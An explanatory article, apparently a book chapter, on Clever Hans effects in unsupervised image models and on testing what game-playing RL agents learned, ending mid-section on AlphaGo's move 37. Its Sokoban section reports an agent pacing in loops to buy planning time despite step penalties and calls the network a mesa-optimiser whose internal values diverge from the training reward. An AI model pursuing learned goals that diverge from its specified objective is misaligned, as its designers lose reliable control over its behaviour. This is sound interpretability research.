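Researchers call a right answer for the wrong reason a Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed his ability. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the feat with a simple intervention test. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's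 posture. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag found on many of the horse pictures.

That classifier was trained with supervised learning, in which every training example includes the correct answer. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in models that learn without such answers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of their study in 2025.

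### Two collections of X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues simulated conditions early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when scans of infected patients were scarce. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a collection on GitHub. The NIH images dated from 1992 to 2015, so none showed COVID-19. The GitHub images came from many places and included 342 COVID-positive and 193 COVID-negative scans.

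A model called PubMedCLIP turned each image into a list of numbers, called a representation. The model began as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions, and was then trained further on captioned radiology images. Captions are a kind of label, but Kauffmann and colleagues count the model as unsupervised because nobody gave it labels for this particular task. They compared two images by multiplying the corresponding numbers in their lists and adding up the results.

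They then trained a simple classifier on the representations to detect COVID-19. Its output is equivalent to a weighted sum of a new image's similarities to the training images, so any flaw in the similarities can affect the diagnosis.

On 140 test images, the classifier's accuracy was 88.6 percent, averaged over positive and negative cases. It classified all 45 NIH images correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2 percent. All the false alarms came from GitHub, where it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative images (40 percent). With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent.

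The overall score looks less impressive because an image's source is a strong clue to its label. Without using any information about the lungs, a rule that called every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would correctly label all 70 positive cases and 45 of the 70 negative ones, for an average accuracy of 82.1 percent.

### How BiLRP splits a similarity into pairs

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find out why PubMedCLIP represented certain X-rays as similar. BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, divides a similarity score into contributions from pairs of features, one from each image.

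An invented example shows the idea. Suppose a representation is a single number: three times the strength of a written annotation plus the strength of a shadow on the lung. Image A has an annotation of strength 1 and a shadow of strength 2, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. Image B has an annotation of strength 1 and a shadow of strength 1, which gives 3 + 1 = 4. Their similarity is 20, and multiplying out the brackets shows where it comes from:

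$$(3 + 2)(3 + 1) = 9 + 3 + 6 + 2$$

The pair of annotations contributes 9 to the similarity and the pair of shadows only 2. The other two terms each pair an annotation in one image with a shadow in the other. Both patients have a shadow on the lung, but the match between the shadows accounts for a tenth of the similarity.

In a deep network, the numbers pass through many layers, so the brackets can't simply be multiplied out. BiLRP traces the contributions backwards:

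1. Compute the two representations. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number for image $x$, the similarity is $\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$.
2. Take one of these numbers for the first image and divide it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. If neuron $j$ contributed $z_{jk}$ to neuron $k$, and $R_k$ is the amount that neuron $k$ has to pass down, neuron $j$ receives
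$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{i} z_{ik}} R_k.$$
3. Repeat this layer by layer until every pixel has a share of the number.
4. Do the same for the second image. Multiply each pixel's share in one image by each pixel's share in the other, and add up these products over all the numbers in the representation.
5. Combine neighbouring pixels into patches, and draw lines between the pairs of patches that contribute most.

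Eberle and colleagues proved that, in a common type of network, the contributions add up exactly to the similarity if the neurons have no constant offsets. They also tested BiLRP on a network trained to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences, a task for which the right explanation is known. BiLRP came closer to that explanation than three simpler methods. This is good evidence that the method works, though a digit-matching network is much simpler than CLIP.

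For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the lines connected written annotations in one image with those in the other. A related analysis found that annotations also contributed to the classifier's negative results, but these annotations were typically in the upper right corner. Kauffmann and colleagues think this explains the false alarms. NIH images made up 94 percent of the negative training examples, and the negative GitHub images lacked the annotations typical of NIH images, so they contained little that would lead the classifier to label them negative.

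Heatmaps like these, which researchers also draw for game-playing agents, suggest an explanation but do not test it. Kauffmann and colleagues did not erase the annotations to see whether the diagnoses changed. The closest test is an experiment cited in *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), in which hiding the lungs did not affect how well some other models detected COVID-19. Those models must have used something outside the lungs, but the experiment does not show that they used text.

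### Trucks, fish and people

Kauffmann and colleagues did run an intervention test on photographs. They took pictures of eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained classifiers on the representations of three general-purpose models: CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. For comparison, they used a network of the same design trained with labels.

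BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the lower left corner of both. If the logo mattered, adding one to every picture of a truck should make CLIP mistake other trucks for garbage trucks. As predicted, adding the logos lowered CLIP's accuracy from 85.0 to 80.5 percent, and 55.1 percent of its errors were wrong guesses of "garbage truck", compared with less than 15 percent for the other models.

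| Test pictures | CLIP | SimCLR | BarlowTwins | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 85.0% | 74.8% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Trucks with added logo | 80.5% | 74.5% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| Fish | 86.5% | 82.2% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| Fish with people | 83.8% | 78.6% | 75.6% | 84.2% |
| Fish without people | 82.5% | 78.4% | 81.1% | 81.9% |

The fish results are harder to interpret. Many of the pictures show someone holding a catch, and in all three unsupervised models BiLRP attributed the similarity between pictures to the people, not the fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only pictures with people and reweighted the classes more evenly, SimCLR's accuracy fell by 3.6 points and BarlowTwins' by 7.5. But every model also scored lower on pictures without people than on the full set. A test set's average can't be higher than the averages of both its parts, so the reweighting must explain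 some of the fall. SimCLR did about equally well with and without people, and only BarlowTwins was clearly less accurate on pictures with people.

The errors are better evidence. In more than 70 percent of their mistakes on pictures with people, SimCLR and BarlowTwins guessed one of the six fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4 percent for the network trained with labels.

Nobody specified which features the models should use, but the training methods plausibly explain these differences. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn by taking two random crops of the same picture, altering the colours, and making the two representations similar. A person in the middle of the picture is likely to appear in both crops and is therefore reliable for matching them, while a logo in the corner often falls outside a crop. CLIP instead learns to make an image's representation similar to that of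 its own caption, and writing, faces and other identifying details often help with that.

### Missed defects after better resizing

Factories use unsupervised models to find faulty products, because defects are too rare and varied to collect many examples. A simple detector called D2Neighbors stores pictures of flawless products. It scores a new picture by its squared pixel differences from the stored ones, giving the nearest pictures the most weight. A high score signals a defect. Kauffmann and colleagues studied the five product types it worked well on: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

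Kauffmann and colleagues separated each score into contributions from coarse and fine detail. The real defects showed up mostly at medium levels of detail, but part of the score came from very fine patterns, such as toothbrush bristles and the stripes in wood. These patterns depended on how the software had shrunk the pictures. The original method kept single pixels and discarded their neighbours, which left the images grainy. When the researchers switched to a better method that smooths pictures while shrinking them, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. Smoothing removed the fine differences that had been adding to every score, so many faulty products no longer scored high enough to be flagged.

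The severity of this problem depends on the distance formula. Suppose a defect changes ten pixels by 1 each, while harmless graininess changes 10,000 pixels by 0.05 each. The defect adds 10 to the score whether the formula uses plain differences, squared differences or fourth powers, but the graininess adds 500, 25 and about 0.06 respectively. The results followed the same order. F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed defects and false alarms, fell most with plain differences (from 0.93 to 0.74), less with squared differences (from 0.92 to 0.80) and least with fourth powers (from 0.91 to 0.83).

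PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares features from a trained network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85.

### Learning method or training data

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning arise less from the data than from the learning method. The factory experiment supports this, because the damage varied with the distance formula even though the pictures stayed the same. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), where they compared three types of detector on the same pictures and found that each used irrelevant features in its own way.

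Their argument is weaker for CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures while the other two models learned from pictures alone, so the models differ in data as well as method. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, kept the method fixed and varied the data. They examined LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, and found that more than half of the images contained writing, which the captions often repeated. They then trained CLIP models under the same settings on different parts of the collection. Those trained on captions that repeated the writing learned to spot text but lost most of their general ability to recognise images.

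The two explanations seem to work together. CLIP's objective rewards any feature that helps match a picture with its caption, and the data determine how often writing in the picture helps. The X-ray classifier had an additional problem that came entirely from the data, because merging the two collections made an image's source a strong clue to its diagnosis.

Research on cancer images also points to both causes. Pathology foundation models learn from millions of microscope images of tissue, and developers build diagnostic tools on top of them. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten such models by whether an image's nearest neighbours shared its cancer type or its hospital. Cancer type dominated in only one, Virchow2. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work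 to 20 models and 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in every model. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of this work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. One classifier labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal because it associated the source hospital with healthy samples.

Across the 20 models, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness to such differences. Models trained on more data often differ in size and design too, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of data. According to BIFOLD, models that combine images with text reports were among the most robust, so matching images with text doesn't always make a model rely more on irrelevant features.

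### Repairs

Kauffmann and colleagues tried to repair the underlying models, so that every classifier built on them would benefit. In CLIP, they removed the early-layer feature maps that responded most strongly to text. Removing five maps raised accuracy on trucks with an added logo from 80.5 to 85.0 percent and left accuracy on the original pictures almost unchanged, at 85.2 percent. Removing 20 lowered both figures to 81.2 percent, so the repair works only if it removes fairly few maps.

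Kauffmann and colleagues blurred all images for the factory detectors before training and testing. After the change in resizing, D2Neighbors scored 0.93 with the blur and 0.80 without it, and PatchCore scored 0.96 with the blur and 0.85 without it. The blur suits these products, but it could hide very fine defects. They did not try to repair the X-ray or fish models.

Later repairs to CLIP target attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between areas of an image. *Dyslexify* (2025) switches off the heads that carry information about text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, instead reduce such heads' attention to the image. They tested five versions of CLIP on pictures with misleading writing, such as a cat with the word "Goose" over it. Accuracy on these pictures improved by up to 46.9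 percent, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 1 percent.

Pathology models have proved harder to repair. Kömen and colleagues found that corrections applied after training considerably reduced the risk of errors caused by differences between hospitals but did not eliminate it. Averages can also hide the remaining failures. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), even models that usually gave more weight to biology than to technical differences did the reverse for some images.

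## Breakout and Sokoban: testing whether a network has the strategy observers see

An agent that plays a game makes thousands of choices in a row, whereas a model that compares X-rays gives one answer per pair of images. People who watch the agent tend to see a strategy in its choices. A famous example comes from DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2015. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, the list of possible actions and the score. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, it outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games.

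One of those games was Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock bricks out of a wall. DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind. Google Research called this kind of strategy "surprisingly far-sighted". Observers can see the tunnel on the screen, but it is less clear whether the network learned to make and use tunnels, a skill that should work anywhere along the wall, or only a habit of sending the ball to one place.

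### Q-learning and the value of a tunnel

DQN stands for deep Q-network. $Q(s, a)$ is an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then always choosing the action with the highest estimate. After each step, Q-learning corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha \left[ r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - Q(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. There are far too many possible screens for a table of estimates, so DQN instead adjusts a network's weights to shrink this difference.

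The update spreads value backwards in time. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An action that immediately breaks a brick earns one point, and its estimate rises to 0.5. The next time the agent takes the action that leads up to this one, it earns no reward, but the estimate for that earlier action still rises to $0.5 \times 0.99 \times 0.5$, or about 0.25. After many games, even paddle movements long before a run of points have gained value.

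A tunnel produces such a run. A ball behind the wall bounces between the bricks and the ceiling, breaking many bricks without returning to the paddle, where the agent might miss it. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary shot breaks one brick every 40 steps and a ball behind the wall breaks one every five. At a discount factor of 0.99, breaking eleven bricks with ordinary shots is worth about 2.0. Breaking one brick at step 40 to get through, then ten more from behind, is worth about 5.8.

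This arithmetic explains why training favours behaviour that opens tunnels, but it doesn't show what the network has learned. Every game of Breakout starts with the same complete wall. A policy that always sends the ball to the same spot will dig a tunnel there, and it can score as highly as a policy that finds the weakest column and aims at it. Training on ordinary games therefore does little to favour one policy over the other.

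### Saliency maps

Researchers often try to see what a network has learned by drawing a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of the screen that most affect its output. One method blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network again and measures how much the action scores change, then repeats this for every patch. Other methods calculate the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, or paint over a whole object with the background colour. BiLRP, which traced the X-ray matches to written annotations, draws a related map for pairs of images.

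A saliency map for a Breakout agent may light up around a gap in the bricks, and researchers may take this as a sign that the agent is aiming there. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how often researchers test such interpretations. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents, from 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took a bright region as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was just more saliency maps from extra runs of the game. Some claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone would show this to be false.

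If the brightness means that the network has detected a half-finished tunnel, the brightness should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this with Toybox, a rebuilt version of three Atari games that lets researchers pause play, move objects and resume. Moving the bricks is a better test than blurring the screen because the network still receives a picture that the game could draw.

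They slid the brick pattern sideways, mirrored it alone, and mirrored it together with the ball and paddle. The brightness did not move with the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and neither mirrored screen produced a mirrored map. The brightness in the original map therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not only on its presence.

This result is weaker evidence about DQN than it might seem. Atrey and colleagues trained their agent with a different algorithm, A2C, which learns a policy directly and uses value estimates to guide it. They also tested the maps rather than where the agent aimed the ball. An agent could hit a ball towards any gap on the board and still produce a different map for each gap.

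In another experiment, Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The display was often as bright on the map as the player's character. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less, usually because it died earlier, and the resets and random numbers had the largest effect. But the display's brightness on the map hardly changed. If an agent's behaviour can change this much while its map barely changes, the maps are weak evidence against aiming as well as for it.

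### Walls with one brick left to break

Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, had already directly tested aiming, without looking inside the network. They trained two agents with PPO, another common method for learning a policy, for 10 million and 50 million steps. The agent trained for longer averaged 777 of a possible 864 points, which is very good by ordinary standards.

For each brick in the wall, the researchers removed all the other bricks in its column, so that hitting the remaining brick once would open a tunnel. They gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play to hit it, and repeated each test 30 times. An agent that seeks out tunnels should break through quickly wherever the remaining brick is.

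The median time to remove the brick ranged from 17 steps to 400, depending on its position. Whatever the wall looked like, the agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the agent with more training tended to send it to the central column. Each was good at making only one tunnel, and Foley and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the agents exploit tunnels in general. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) reported the same pattern. Its agent cleared one central column very quickly, cleared the column to the left of it and some bricks at the upper left more slowly, and took about equally long over all the rest. The same research group did both studies with much the same set-up, so *Toybox* is hardly an independent replication.

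The agents did generalise in another way, returning balls launched at many angles that they had probably never met in training. But when the ball came straight down, the better-trained agent sometimes got stuck hitting it repeatedly with the exact centre of the paddle, making no progress.

None of these experiments used DQN, and a handful of agents cannot represent every training method. A network could also aim well in positions that its own play produces but fail when a researcher edits the wall. Still, the results show that an agent with a largely fixed habit can open a tunnel and reach a near-perfect score. The tunnel alone is therefore poor evidence that DQN had a more general strategy.

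### Sokoban and extra time to think

A fixed habit is of little use in Sokoban because the layout changes from level to level. The player pushes boxes onto target squares on a small grid but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The general form of the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

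Designers often give an agent for such a puzzle a model of the game and a search procedure that tries out moves in the model. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained a network called DRC with an ordinary RL algorithm and gave it neither. DRC has a memory laid out like the board. In the version that most later studies examine, each square has 32 numbers in each of three layers. Each update changes a square's numbers based on the numbers on that square and its neighbours. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move.

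After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 percent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Two networks with structures designed to encourage planning solved 84 and 56 percent. Guez and colleagues then forced the trained agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Nothing on the board changed, but the network could keep updating its memory. The agent's success rate on harder levels rose by about 5 percent. A recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not benefit.

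Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach. They treated an agent as planning, whatever went on inside it, if it coped with new situations, learned from relatively little data and made good use of extra thinking time. The use of extra time is the most suggestive of these signs, because more time wouldn't improve a simple reflex. But an agent following a complicated set of learned rules might also need several updates to settle on a move, without ever considering a sequence of future moves.

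### Reading future moves with linear probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of planning inside the network. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. An agent can meet this definition without a separate model of the game, but good results alone are not enough.

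Researchers had already probed DeepMind's AlphaZero for human chess concepts, but Bush and colleagues looked for the agent's own future moves. For every square, they tried to read from the network's memory the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each had five possible values: up, down, left, right or never. They took the correct values from the agent's later moves in 3,000 recorded games.

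Their tool was a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as its input. Let $g$ be the list of 32 numbers for one square in one layer. The probe has its own list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each possible value $k$. It computes a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results, and picks the value with the highest score.

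The probes were deliberately simple, with only 160 weights. A powerful classifier might work out a solution from the layout of the board, and then we could learn nothing about the agent from its success. As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board instead of the memory, and it did much worse. It barely helped to also give a probe the memory of the eight surrounding squares, so the network stores its predictions about a square mostly at that square.

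The probes' predictions look like a plan when drawn across the whole board, where arrows form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues read the memory after every update and watched these routes form. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In one level, the probes first showed a direct but impossible route, then a longer one that worked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the predictions matched its later moves increasingly well.

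The evidence that the network evaluates plans is the weakest part of the case at this stage. It is mostly selected examples in which a bad route disappears, which could happen for other reasons.

### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the agent acts on its apparent plan, Bush and colleagues edited the memory and watched what happened. The edit adds a probe's weights to the numbers for a square:

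$$g' = g + w_k$$

For example, suppose the memory $g$ is (0.8, 1.5) and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "right" and (0, 1) for "never". The probe scores "right" at 0.8 and "never" at 1.5, so its output is "never". Adding the weights for "right" changes the memory to (1.8, 1.5), and the output becomes "right". The arithmetic guarantees this change in the probe's output, but the agent's behaviour changes only if the rest of the network uses the same numbers.

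The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. The researchers then edited the network's activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with a direction. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using the weights of untrained probes.

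| Layer edited | Agent took long path | Same, untrained probe | Box took long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits clearly work, and the plan the probes decode afterwards matches the agent's new route. The comparison figures are less reliable than they look, because results varied enormously from one untrained probe to the next. An arbitrary disturbance can evidently push the agent off the short path quite often. The levels were also simple and offered the agent a workable alternative route.

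Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a harder version of this test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained their own DRC network and edited its memory on difficult standard levels, usually to send a box in a direction that the agent had not chosen. The edits worked 49.3 percent of the time on average, and often failed when the push would have left a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions worked without leaving a box stuck.

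Edits to the agent's own walking direction worked only 7.1 percent of the time on average, or 20.7 percent by the more generous count. So on difficult levels, the plan for the boxes seems to drive behaviour, and the walking directions that a probe reads seem to be mostly a by-product. The probe used by Taufeeque and colleagues correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

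### Walking in circles

The 2024 study also found that, early in a level, the agent sometimes walked in a loop and returned to its starting point without touching a box, even though it lost 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent did this to gain time for planning, since this version had no way to stand still.

The researchers tested the idea in several ways. At the start of a loop, the agent's plan was worse than at comparable moments in other games (an F1 score of 51 percent compared with 68), and it then improved about 60 percent faster per step than outside loops. Making the agent wait six steps at the beginning of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers instead made it wait just before a loop, for as long as the loop would have lasted, it then followed the same route as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps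 in 60 percent of levels.

They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty fell, waiting replaced much of the walking, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. (The share of levels the agents solved also fell, from about 70 percent to about 60.) Some loops are probably accidents, but most of this explanation's predictions held up, and they could easily have failed. The designers penalized every step to make the agent quick, but training still produced an agent that took a few extra steps because their benefit outweighed the penalty.

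### How the network builds a route

It was harder to settle whether the agent searches, in the sense of comparing several plans and choosing the best. Bush and colleagues thought its behaviour strongly resembled a search working from boxes and targets at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it assigned a value to each plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not compare plans and choose the best.

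A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the procedure in the network's weights. The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and found that many could be read without a probe. A high value on a square in a "right" channel, for example, is the network's prediction that a box on that square will move right. They counted 59 of these path channels, including some for the agent's own movement and some that combine several directions.

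The network builds a route in roughly this way:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board switch on short pieces of route next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each piece. A high value for "right" on one square raises the value for "right" on the square where the box would land. Similar weights run backwards from the targets, and weaker ones let a route turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase its last few squares, which gives another route a chance to grow.
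4. Where two routes want to push the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with the slightly higher value soon wins.

The researchers tested this account by disabling parts of the network. When they wiped the path channels' stored values at each step, so that these channels could not carry a plan forward, the success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and wiping 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels wiped does not explain the difference. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other left both routes active. The main features also appeared in four other networks the researchers had trained separately.

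The account gives much firmer support to the claim that the network evaluates plans, because several candidate routes exist at once and the network discards those that run into walls. But nothing in the path channels measures the length of a route. The network usually settles on a short route because it connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. If "evaluating" a plan means predicting whether it will work, the agent plans in the sense that Bush and colleagues defined. Researchers have not found it estimating the return of each plan and choosing the plan with the highest.

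Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term for a learned system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning. They point out that the training reward penalises every step, while the values in the network's path channels do not. The difference is harmless here because the race between routes restores the preference for short ones.

### Foraging without a map

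In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents that see only a 9-by-11-square window of a world 96 squares on each side. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Its reward depends on how many of four levels (health, food, drink and energy) are above half. It is not directly rewarded for exploring or remembering places.

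In a new world, trained agents first walked in widening loops around their starting point and later returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. In a statistical model of these choices 50 steps before each meal, the agents preferred places where they had eaten less often, which makes sense because cows run out, and avoided places where they had met more predators. Replacing the network's recurrent memory with one that forgets everything between steps made performance much worse.

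Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the behaviour "planning-like", and the evidence supports little more than that. To measure how far ahead the agents plan, they trained decoders, much like the Sokoban probes, to recover an agent's future position from its memory. But an agent that follows a habitual route also has a predictable future position, so decoding alone doesn't show that it plans. They also varied the training objective, but they did not edit a trained agent to make it carry out a different plan. In some experiments, they also trained the network to output its own position. Agents without this extra objective did worse in large worlds, so part of the agents' ability to track their position came from an objective that the designers had specified.

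### Exploring before any reward

In single-goal contrastive RL, the designers give the agent one target state and no reward. The agent still explores widely and learns useful skills before it first reaches the target. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

The algorithm learns to represent a state and an action as one list of numbers, $\phi(s, a)$, and a possible future state as another, $\psi(s_f)$. Training makes $\phi(s, a)$ similar to the $\psi$ of states that followed, and dissimilar to the $\psi$ of states from elsewhere in the agent's experience. To reach a target $g$, the agent then favours actions for which $\phi(s, a) \cdot \psi(g)$ is high.

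Bastankhah and colleagues assume that training succeeds in making $\phi(s, a)$ equal to the average $\psi$ of the states that follow, with later ones counted for less. Then

$$\phi(s, a) \cdot \psi(g) = (1 - \gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t) \cdot \psi(g) \right].$$

Apart from the constant in front, the right-hand side is an expected return. The agent behaves as if it received a reward in each state equal to that state's similarity to the target, even though nobody specified such a reward.

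Before training, all states have nearly the same representation, so they all resemble the target. As the agent gathers experience in one room of a maze, the algorithm has to learn which of that room's states follow which. The features these states share don't help with this, and because each representation has a fixed length, they take up space that could encode differences. Training therefore removes the shared features, and the room stops resembling the target. Unvisited rooms still resemble it, so the agent moves on to them. Once the agent reaches the target, the states along the successful path become more similar to the target, and the agent starts to repeat that path.

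The researchers proved a version of the first part of this account, in which the similarity falls to zero. The proof holds the target's representation fixed and assumes that the starting representations share a component that points towards it. They did not prove the second part, the high similarity along a successful path, but they observed it in their experiments. When they altered the similarities directly, the agent was drawn, as predicted, to places whose representations were similar to the target's, even when those places were far from the target.

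The same exploration appears without a neural network. Bastankhah and colleagues found it in a version that stores its representations in a table, which they tested on a four-room maze and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs. The exploration required a low-rank representation, which describes many states with comparatively few numbers, so that states have to share components. In *Pokémon Red*, Whidden had to add a reward for novelty to make his agent explore, and the reward backfired. Here, a preference for unvisited places follows from the objective and the form of the representation.

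### What watching, mapping, probing and editing can establish

Watching an agent shows that a behaviour occurs, and researchers can learn much more by changing the scene first. They learned more about aiming from the test with nearly finished tunnels than from any heatmap, although the test used no information from inside the network. Such tests are limited because two networks can behave alike on every board the researchers try and still behave differently on a new one.

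A saliency map shows which parts of the screen affect the network's output when they are disturbed in a particular way. It can suggest features to test, such as a gap in the wall or a displayed score, but it cannot identify the concept behind the sensitivity. Where an observer sees a tunnel, the network may represent only the upper right of the screen.

Probes show that the network's memory contains certain information in an easily readable form, but they may mix numbers the network uses with others that merely vary along with them. Taufeeque and colleagues give this as the reason that edits to the agent-movement channels they had identified worked 53.2 percent of the time, while edits based on a probe worked 20.7 percent of the time. Editing can expose this mixing, because changing a number affects behaviour only if the network uses it. But a strong edit can put the network in a state that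 never arises in play, and in the 2024 study strong edits sometimes made the agent act at random.

Tracing the weights takes the most work and allows the most specific predictions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to boards larger than those in its training, and it solved zigzag corridors on grids up to 15 squares wide. It failed at 16, however much time it had to compute. The later work suggested that long routes fade unless the weights that extend them are strong enough. When the researchers multiplied those weights by 1.4, the agent solved a level 40 squares wide.

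## Go and chess: moves outside human practice

The Sokoban network learned to plan although its designers gave it no search procedure. DeepMind's engineers did write a search procedure for AlphaGo, which learned which moves are worth considering and which positions are good. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. People have recorded professional games for centuries, so a program's moves can be compared with many human ones.

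### Move 37

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit", placing a stone diagonally above one of Lee's to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo did this on the fifth line from the edge, whereas players learn to do it on the third or fourth because a higher stone lets the opponent take too much territory underneath.

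David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, later recalled that Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, recalled that staff there spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the move was for. Dharna and colleagues quote both men. These are recollections, but Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, also mentions creative moves that surprised the expert commentators.

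AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022).

AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that the shoulder hit was a good move. Better evidence comes from KataGo, a later program that also plays above human level. In AI Sensei's analysis, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. But the two programs learned in similar ways, so they could share a misjudgement.

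### How the search can reach an unlikely move

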